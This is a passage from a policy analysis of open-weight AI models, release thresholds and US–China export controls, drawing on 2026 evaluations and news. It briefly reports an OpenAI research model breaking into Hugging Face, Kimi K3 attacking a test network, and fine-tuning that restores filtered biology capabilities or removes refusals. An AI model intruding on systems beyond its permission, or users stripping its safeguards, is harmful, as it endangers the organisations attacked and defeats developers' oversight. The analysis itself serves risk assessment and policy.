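Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't adapt within a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos seems right about the small, badly maintained networks that Kimi K3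 could threaten, because their owners are the least likely to install new defences. Nothing comparable offsets the danger in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software patch.

### Safeguards inside published weights

Because users can undo a model's refusals, some developers also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

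The clearest tests of data filtering come from specialised biology models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one, Evo 2, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how other researchers partly restored the missing ability by training the published model further. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) presents tests of whether a filtered model can still predict, for example, the effects of mutations and how harmful a virus is. GovAI concludes that filtering slows adversaries but does not stop them. The extra training has historically taken time and skill, which AI coding agents may increasingly supply.

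A general-purpose model with internet access can also look up public material that was left out of its training data. Filtering probably works best against material that is rare or hard to interpret without background knowledge, and worst against facts that a search would find.

Filtering still helps, because it keeps a capability from the many people who would use a model as downloaded. But one skilled person can restore the capability and post the altered copy for everyone else.

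### What people can already download

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, August 2025) is the most direct study of a downloadable model's biological risks. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse. The researchers report that this copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It might have been marginally better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release. The method is sound because it tests what an adversary could turn the weights into. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and stronger open-weight models have appeared since.

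For those newer models, much of the public biology evidence is about which questions they will answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists. The most cautious closed model refused almost all of the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. A model that answers may still lack the knowledge to help, and the test does not yet grade how useful the answers are.

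Open models also show signs of competence in biology. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, an expert graded answers to a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each got 85 percent at their highest settings, and Claude Opus 5 got 75 percent. This is weak evidence because it comes from one question and one grader. SecureBio provides stronger evidence, estimating that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones. If that holds for biology, the best downloadable models in December 2026 are stronger than the closed models used in both novice trials and should give at least as much help. Novices using them would then do much better on written problems and perhaps slightly better at lab work.

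None of these tests gave novices both a downloadable model and a laboratory. The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 did not cover biology. In October 2026, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and promised to release its weights by 4 November. Moonshot's own results put the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one coding test. The clearest demonstration of danger from an open-weight model is still Kimi K3's one complete attack, on a deliberately weak network that the testers had already given it access to.

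## Can model weights be controlled like nuclear material or missiles?

An agreement on open-weight releases is useful only if it keeps dangerous models from terrorists for long enough to matter. Exporters that refused to sell parts probably delayed some nuclear and missile programmes by years, because buyers had to find another seller or learn to make the parts themselves. But anyone who has a model's weights can copy them perfectly for almost no money, and open-weight models now match the best closed ones within months.

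### What made earlier controls workable

| Property | Enriched uranium | Missile parts | Pathogens | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few governments and companies with enrichment plants | Companies in the MTCR's 35 member states, China, North Korea and a few others | Nature, culture collections, laboratories, DNA companies | A handful of American and Chinese companies for the best models; more for older capabilities |
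| Cost of another copy | Months of work in an industrial plant | Nearly as much as the original | Low for a skilled laboratory | Almost nothing |
| Physical traces | Large plants, radioactive material | Factories, test flights | Few | None from copying; large data centres for training |
| Civilian and military use | Same plants, but few uses | Long-range missiles now look different from space rockets; their parts often do not | Same germs and equipment | Same model |
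| Threshold | Degree of enrichment | 500 kg over 300 km | None; the purpose decides | Test results, which depend on the tester |
| How long denial lasts | Probably years in Iran's case | Years, but less where North Korea would sell | Decades against terrorists, mainly because the work is difficult | About three to seven months now; longer under an agreement |

Model weights differ from nuclear material and missiles mainly in how easily they can be copied. A government that obtains enough enriched uranium for one bomb needs an enrichment plant or another seller to build a second. This limit on physical goods is partly why the missile exporters' rules remained useful after China sold missiles to Saudi Arabia. Someone who obtains a model's weights can give them to a million people and still have them, so a single release can end control over that level of capability everywhere.

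Governments could also guard and search for physical material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make.

Inspectors can also measure enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. Testers can only infer how dangerous a model is, and their results depend on how hard they try to draw out its capabilities. UK AISI thinks its cyber tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. Two governments could test the same model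 honestly and still disagree about whether it exceeded the release threshold.

Chips are a better counterpart to enriched uranium than weights are. They are physical, expensive and countable, and few companies can make them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies. But chip controls can only slow the training of future models, and they can't stop a laboratory from publishing weights it already has. Washington also uses chip controls mainly to hold China back, so the two governments are unlikely to agree on them, even though chips are the easiest part of AI to control.

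### When a technology is everywhere

Almost every weapons technology has some civilian use, so dual use alone can't explain why some arms control agreements fail. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two properties of the technology matter. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use. When this is difficult, the parties need better intelligence or intrusive inspections to detect cheating. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors checking one weapon will also learn about other military and commercial activities, so governments will not want to let them in.

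An agreement is hardest to reach when a technology is widely used and its military uses are difficult to distinguish from its civilian ones, because the parties then need inspections that they cannot accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They studied 24 technologies, some over more than one period, and put five cases in the dead zone: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections.

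A technology can become easier to control over time, as rockets did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans asked for inspections, which Moscow rejected. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Washington could now tell the two apart without inspections, so it stopped demanding them, and the two sides agreed on missile limits.

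Civilian and military nuclear technology remained hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. Governments still accepted inspectors because visiting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's army or industry. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no wider security concern.

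Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. This is a good reason to doubt that Washington and Beijing could limit the AI their own armed forces build, but an agreement on releases would require much less, because publication is visible. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology is in the dead zone.

The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that a government can respond only after the damage is done. This is particularly serious for weights because nobody can recall them once they are released. Acting earlier would require testing models before release, and a government might fear that the tests would reveal its companies' secrets to a rival.

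### How many months could two countries buy?

The frontier lag is the time between the best closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On 3 December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and that Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind.

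The lag seems to be longer for cyberattack capabilities. UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and Barry estimated six to seven months in October. UK AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

These estimates compare open-weight models with models that companies have released to customers. Companies also have models they use only internally, such as the OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The gap between open-weight models and the best existing models is therefore larger than estimated.

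An agreement might lengthen the delay between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with similar capabilities. Anthropic released its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In June, Z.ai published the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be similar to Opus 4.6 at cyberattack. UK AISI agreed on short tasks, though GLM-5.2 did less well on long simulated attacks. For about four months, people could get this level of help only from companies that could screen their requests, but since June anyone has been able to download a model that provides it.

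If the United States and China had agreed beforehand to withhold all weights at this level, GLM-5.2 would have stayed closed, and terrorists would have had to wait for a developer in a third country to publish equivalent weights. It is hard to say how long that would have taken. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If a third country had also trailed by seven months, it could have published equivalent weights in September 2026, and the agreement would have delayed terrorists' access by three months. A 14-month lag would have moved publication to April 2027 and extended the delay to ten months.

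The longer estimate is more plausible, because other countries have much less computing power than China. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and China about 15 percent. An agreement would also prevent developers elsewhere from building on the strongest Chinese models, as they can now. The two countries might therefore delay a given capability by roughly a year, but probably not indefinitely.

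An agreement signed now could not recover GLM-5.2 or its successors. The release threshold would have to be set above the models people can already download and raised each time somebody published a stronger one.

### Ways around an agreement

Theft is the most direct way to get weights that a company has not released. The American research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but it would need the fifth to stop the most capable states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* reported in September 2024 that no company had reached the third level, though some have probably improved their security since then. A government that steals weights has a reason to keep them secret, so terrorists would gain more from a criminal or an employee who posted them online.

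Distillation does not require access to a model's weights. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them. A company that sells access to its model can therefore keep the weights secret and still have some of the model's capabilities copied.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but the technique is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard practice in talks that July. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered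 it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies said it was one of several factors.

If the American official is right, much of the progress in open models comes from closed ones, and the developers of closed models could lengthen the frontier lag by catching customers who distil them. An agreement on releases that ignored distillation would then leave third countries an easy way to catch up. If the people close to the Chinese companies are right, better policing of distillation would help less, because those companies could make much of the same progress without it.

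Falling costs make a capability harder to deny to others. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. These figures concern running models that someone else has trained, and Gomes notes that training has not become cheap in the same way. But a developer in France, India or the Gulf could defeat a release threshold by reaching a capability that the leaders reached a year or two earlier, and it would have better methods and cheaper chips than they had then.

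### Permanent denial or time to prepare?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the fullest case for treating AI like older weapons technology. It proposes that publishing dangerous weights be banned and that governments track advanced chips, much as they account for fissile material. Companies would protect their weights from theft and build safeguards into their public models to keep terrorists from misusing them.

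In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that terrorists may use AI to cause a catastrophe but rejects nonproliferation as the remedy. She distinguishes controlling the most advanced models from controlling a fixed capability. The most advanced models become more expensive with each generation, so only a few companies can build them, and governments can watch those companies. But a terrorist who wants to make smallpox needs only a model good enough for that task, and once one company has built such a model, others can match it at a rapidly falling cost.

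Toner illustrates the difference by imagining that a bomb required less uranium, and less enriched uranium, every year. Governments could at first watch a few large plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build it, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses.

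Toner would instead treat the frontier lag as an "adaptation buffer". The best closed models show what terrorists will soon be able to do, and society can use the remaining time to prepare. Power companies could improve their computer security, for example, and governments could stockpile protective equipment, screen DNA orders and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun.

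The two positions differ less than they seem to on whether to restrict a particular release. Toner supports limited, targeted efforts to delay the spread of a capability, and the dated example suggests that an American–Chinese agreement could achieve such a delay. They disagree more about what should follow. The evidence so far suggests that Toner is right about falling costs, and if so, governments would waste the delay by treating it as permanent.

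The buffer is now short for much of this work. Four months might be enough to repair a known flaw in widely used software, but it is not enough to develop a vaccine or replace a hospital's old computers. Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to work out how to attack the unrepaired browser. It did this for six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

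Defenders were already under strain that month, when so many serious software flaws came to light that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees this strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. More time would help defenders, although much of the strain may come from AI in general rather than open-weight models.

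### Who is delayed?

A delay can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a mathematical model of the problem. It divides users into sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and defenders. When a company withholds a model, each group looks for a substitute. A group that finds one at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). The capability that immediate publication would add for the group at that time is therefore

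gain = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group.

The paper uses illustrative rates of 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means that without publication they would wait an average of about 13 and 17 months for a comparable model. After one year, publication would add 39 percent of the model's full usefulness for sophisticated adversaries and 50 percent for defenders, because more defenders would otherwise still be waiting. In this case, withholding the model delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. But opportunistic attackers may have almost no other way to get such a model, so publication would give them nearly all of its usefulness.

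To compare release policies, the paper adds up their effects over time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the general benefit of access, H is the expected harm and ρ reduces the weight of later years. H rises when adversaries gain on defenders and when opportunistic attacks increase. I is a single deduction for lasting losses, including the risk of releasing something that nobody can recall.

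The paper compares four policies: keeping the model closed, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, and publishing it immediately with either safeguards or minimal restrictions. Under the main assumptions, a 1.72-year head start for defenders is narrowly the best policy. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards is best in 43.6 percent, a head start in 31.3 percent, keeping the model closed in 18.3 percent, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent.

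These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges of values chosen for the test. Keeping the model closed is best in 32.3 percent of combinations with wider ranges and 7.7 percent with narrower ones. The paper also lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long adversaries and defenders need to find a substitute. It therefore can't establish which policy a government should choose, but it shows what the choice depends on. Keeping the model closed is best in 2.5 percent of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, compared with 38.2 percent when misuse is in the highest quarter.

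This favours a release agreement aimed at terrorists more than one aimed at states. A state can steal weights, distil a closed model or train its own, whereas a small terrorist group mostly has to wait for somebody to publish weights. Suppose such a group would wait four months on average without an agreement and 14 months with one, as in the more favourable version of the earlier example. In the paper's model, the chance that defenders finish preparing first is μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the rate at which they finish. The paper sets μ at 2.5 a year, which means defenders take just under five months on average. An agreement would then raise their chance of finishing first from 45 to 74 percent. If the defence took three years on average, as a new vaccine might, the chance would rise only from 10 to 28 percent.

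Developers sometimes delay releases without any agreement. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in tests during this period, after which Z.ai published the weights. This is evidence that a Chinese company can accept the case for delay, but under the paper's main assumptions, a two-week head start would give defenders only about a 9 percent chance of finishing before both the release and the strongest adversaries.

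Restrictions can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July breach because closed commercial models had refused to analyse records containing real attack commands. An agreement that kept stronger models from defenders as well as terrorists would make such cases more common.

### Pushing users out of sight

Gomes objects that restricting open-weight models may move the danger instead of reducing it. People who can't get good models legally may turn to unofficial copies, smuggled chips or providers in countries with little supervision, and nobody could monitor what they do. Countries without the computing power to train their own models would suffer most. Open-weight models are one of their few ways to use advanced AI without sending their data to a foreign company, so they would have a strong reason to evade the restriction.

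As evidence of such displacement, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, despite American export controls. In a 2025 survey of 302 security managers, 69 percent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had forbidden. Both examples show that people evade rules on things they badly want, but they concern broad restrictions on popular products. A threshold that covered only the most dangerous models would leave ordinary users with plenty of good alternatives, and far fewer of them would need to look elsewhere.

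The objection is stronger for governments. If Brazil or India concluded that Washington and Beijing were keeping the best models for themselves, it might pay for a national open-weight model and refuse to apply their threshold. Gomes proposes giving such countries supervised access to computing power and building controls into the chips. These controls could record large training runs and limit what unapproved users do, so weights could circulate while governments supervised the machines that run them. But Gomes accepts that chips already in use would keep working for years without full controls, and Toner doubts that such controls would stop terrorists, who may need only a few chips. Supervised access looks more useful in the near term because it would give other governments a reason not to publish a rival model.

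## What would each government give up by restricting releases?

China would give up more than the United States under a release threshold. The leading American companies already withhold the weights of their best models, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish theirs. In the inequality Δp × H > G, the sacrifice G is therefore larger for China, and a danger great enough for Washington to sign an agreement might not be great enough for Beijing.

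### What open weights bring China

Chinese AI companies are short of chips, and publishing weights helps them manage with fewer. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five percent of America's computing power. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply that it had about 20 percent. American companies also spend far more. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate put the Chinese total as high as $98 billion.

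A company that offers a model only through its own service has to run every request on its own chips. If it publishes the weights, users and cloud companies abroad supply the chips, and outside developers improve the model at their own expense. Publishing weights therefore partly offsets American chip controls, but it helps much less with training, for which Chinese companies still want advanced chips of their own.

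Chinese chipmakers benefit too. Much AI software runs best on chips from the American company Nvidia, because developers wrote it for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. When a Chinese company publishes a model, Huawei can adapt its chips and software to it. Liang told investors that Chinese products were rapidly eroding Nvidia's advantage in software, although it still took four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

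Chinese models have also gained many users abroad. In 2025 people downloaded Chinese open models more often than American ones for the first time. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Low prices help attract users. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to Luong, and the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the two the same overall score.

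The Chinese government hopes to turn this popularity into influence, especially in developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, through which China promises them training and help with AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also come to accept Chinese technical standards, a process Zhang calls "using technology to carry rules".

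Open weights give Chinese AI companies a way to reach paying customers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese customers pay little for text-based AI, so companies look abroad for growth. But many foreign customers don't want to send their data to a Chinese company. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, has said that the company can't enter the American market without being open.

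China would keep some of these benefits under a release threshold. Cheung and Wang point out that Chinese ministries, banks and armed forces want weights so that they can run models offline on secret data. A company could give the weights to them, and to Huawei, privately. Selected foreign cloud companies could also host unpublished models under licence. Amazon already offers GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). However, private licences would not attract the thousands of outside developers who now improve Chinese models for free, or win the same goodwill.

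Some Chinese companies already hold models back for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a service, then went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. Alibaba can experiment because it owns a large cloud business. Moonshot and Z.ai depend more on the attention that published models attract, so they would probably lose most from a release threshold, though they could still publish any model below it.

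### Proposals and rules in China

In July 2026 Chinese officials were considering restrictions while Chinese companies kept publishing models. Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the talks covered models not yet released. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

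Moonshot launched Kimi K3 nine days after the Reuters report and posted the full weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable model.

At the Shanghai conference, leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their weights. Graylin suggests three explanations: officials had not yet told the companies, officials disagreed among themselves, or the government had something narrower in mind than closing weights in general. The rules drafted in October fit the last explanation best.

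Chinese legal scholars had proposed ways to decide which models should stay closed. In May, Chen Bing of Nankai University presented three tiers of technology at a discussion convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Developers would only have to file basic, general-purpose technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Core technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed or be open only to a strictly controlled group.

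Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or could be used to find flaws in computer systems. This is very close to a release threshold aimed at terrorists. As worded, though, the criterion on computer flaws would cover many ordinary coding models, so Huang would need to specify how capable a model must be to count. Chen's top tier is broader still, because a government could say that almost any commercially valuable technology bears on national security. Both schemes remain academic proposals, although a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining tiers to the public by late July.

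On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would cover models trained on sensitive national data, AI that writes and alters malicious code, and AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Exporters would need a licence for AI that helps find flaws in software.

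The official explanation includes the risk from terrorists. Xinhua, the state news agency, quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that malicious-code technology could harm both China's security and everyone else's if non-state actors obtained it. The ministry made no similar argument about AI and pathogens. The draft does ban the export of some pathogen technology, but it lists that ban in its section on medicine.

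The draft would restrict open-weight releases only lightly. A company that wanted to open-source AI technology that requires a licence would get one almost automatically, and technology already in the public domain would need none. This exemption would cover even GLM-5.3, which people could already download, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) notes. Foreigners could also keep using controlled models through apps and other online services.

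Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, a company could remove a design from export controls by publishing it. The Chinese draft instead counts the first publication of a controlled technology as an export. Even if it licensed such releases automatically, the ministry would learn of them beforehand and could later stop the automatic approvals. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, similarly concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off open models but is not doing so.

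So far only a registration rule is in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, a requirement that lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports an announcement on 22 October that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the announcement came from the same CCTV account that had explained the tiers, and that it said companies could continue business as usual.

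### What might change Beijing's mind?

The Chinese government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it evidently did not consider them too dangerous to publish. Webster (2026) starts from this observation in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* and considers four reasons the government might decide differently in future. The essay dates from August, two months before the draft catalogue.

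Webster thinks fear of domestic dissent is an unlikely reason for China to restrict releases. Opponents of the Communist Party could in principle run an uncensored model on their own machines, but they would still have to reach other people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts.

Cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more likely reason for Beijing to restrict releases. A model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which found long-standing flaws in widely used software, could help criminals and hostile governments attack China. Webster doubts that officials would react to a test score alone, because Chinese networks were already vulnerable and an attacker also needs skill and computing power. This concern seems to have grown, since the ministry chose malicious code as its main example in the October draft.

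An experiment showing that a model could help make a biological or chemical weapon might also alarm Chinese leaders. But they could respond by requiring developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals, without stopping publication. Webster leaves open whether such measures would be adequate, but neither is reliable once the weights are public.

Webster's last hypothesis is that Chinese officials may expect the Americans to meet new dangers first, leaving China time to react, because Chinese open models trail the best American ones by some months. Relying on that lag is a reasonable way to learn about models that escape their developers' control, but it is much less useful against terrorists. The best American models are closed, so the first terrorist to get serious help from downloaded weights may well get it from a Chinese model. Chinese officials would then learn of the danger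 only after that model's release.

Reputation could matter as well. Webster expects that China would face recriminations like those over Covid if people traced a cyber catastrophe to a Chinese model. Without that risk, Beijing has little selfish reason to worry about a cyberattack on an American hospital, whereas an epidemic could spread to China.

Chinese officials seem to consider the danger low for now. Graylin reports that when regulators talk about AI safety, they mostly mean controlling information, and that they give comparatively little attention to chemical and biological misuse. Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw signs that this was beginning to change. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the hardware to run a large model at a scale that would threaten China. This argument is weak because a small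 group can rent the hardware.

A low estimate of how much an agreement would reduce risk can easily make it seem not worth signing. Suppose a catastrophic attack would do China $1 trillion of harm. If officials think an agreement would lower the yearly chance of an attack by 1 in 1,000, it is worth $1 billion a year to them. If they think it would lower the chance by only 1 in 20,000, it is worth $50 million a year, which might be less than one successful AI company earns abroad. A frightening experiment or a real attack could raise the estimate twentyfold without changing what China would give up.

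### What Washington would give up

Supporting open models has been official US policy since the AI Action Plan of July 2025, partly for domestic reasons. Start-ups and universities use the free weights, and competition from open models restrains the prices of closed ones. In June 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.48 for an amount of text that cost $50 with Anthropic's strongest public model. Kyle Chan, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, thinks the Trump administration seems to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than it fears Chinese competition.

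A high threshold would affect few American releases, because American open models generally trail the closed ones. But American users would lose access to the strongest Chinese open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic would lose some of their cheapest competitors. An agreement could therefore please American companies that sell closed models and anger the many other businesses that build on open ones. Chinese negotiators would notice that the agreement helped OpenAI and Anthropic.

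The United States has so far not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world but exempted models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that Washington had no legal tool for controlling published weights.

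The US government has found a way to control access to closed models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic revealed that the Commerce Department had ordered it to stop providing its Mythos and Fable 5 models to anyone outside the United States, or to foreign nationals inside it. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company suspended both models for everyone. Paul Triolo told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality.

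The order applied to legitimate users, such as Japanese banks, as well as to terrorists. Institutions in about 15 countries, including American allies, lost access to Mythos, which they had been using to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Around the same time, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that no government could withdraw. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent in a day. By 6 July the Commerce Department had revoked the order, according to a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government. The episode gave foreign governments a good reason to want weights they could keep, which will make it harder to persuade them to accept any later restriction on open models.

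In August the White House and American AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework under which the companies can submit closed models for government review before release. The White House does not plan to publish it. According to Axios, the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. American officials therefore have no comparable arrangement for reviewing open models, which terrorists could download.

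### Terrorists or the rival?

The nuclear exporters and the drafters of Resolution 1540 wanted to keep weapons from third parties. Most of Washington's measures on Chinese AI instead target Chinese companies. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade controls, reports that on 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of companies it believes support the Chinese military. Two weeks later China banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, citing risks to data and supply chains.

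American officials have considered going further. Axios lists an executive order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models, and a plan to put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. Cheung and Wang note that by July people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries. Such measures might protect American data, but they would not stop a terrorist elsewhere from downloading the same weights.

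| Measure | Status | Who loses access | Likely effect on terrorists |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: registration of listed technology exports | In force since 16 October 2026 | Nobody | None yet, but officials learn of some releases beforehand |
| China: export ban on AI for malicious code | Draft | All foreign recipients | Some, if it also stops publication |
| US: order on Mythos and Fable 5 | June 2026; revoked by 6 July | Foreigners, then all users | Small, because open models remained available |
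| US: review of closed models before release | Voluntary since August 2026 | Nobody | None on open models |
| US: removal of DeepSeek | Ordered in October 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | None |
| US: limits on computing power rented abroad | Issued in November 2026 | Chinese AI developers | Indirect, if they slow the next Chinese open models |

The last of these measures closed a gap that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in foreign data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places it in an American debate about how to stay ahead of China. Anthropic and others who favour tight controls say the United States can slow its own most dangerous research without losing its lead only if it slows China as well. That is an argument for restraining a competitor, as CoCom did, and it gives Beijing no reason to cooperate.

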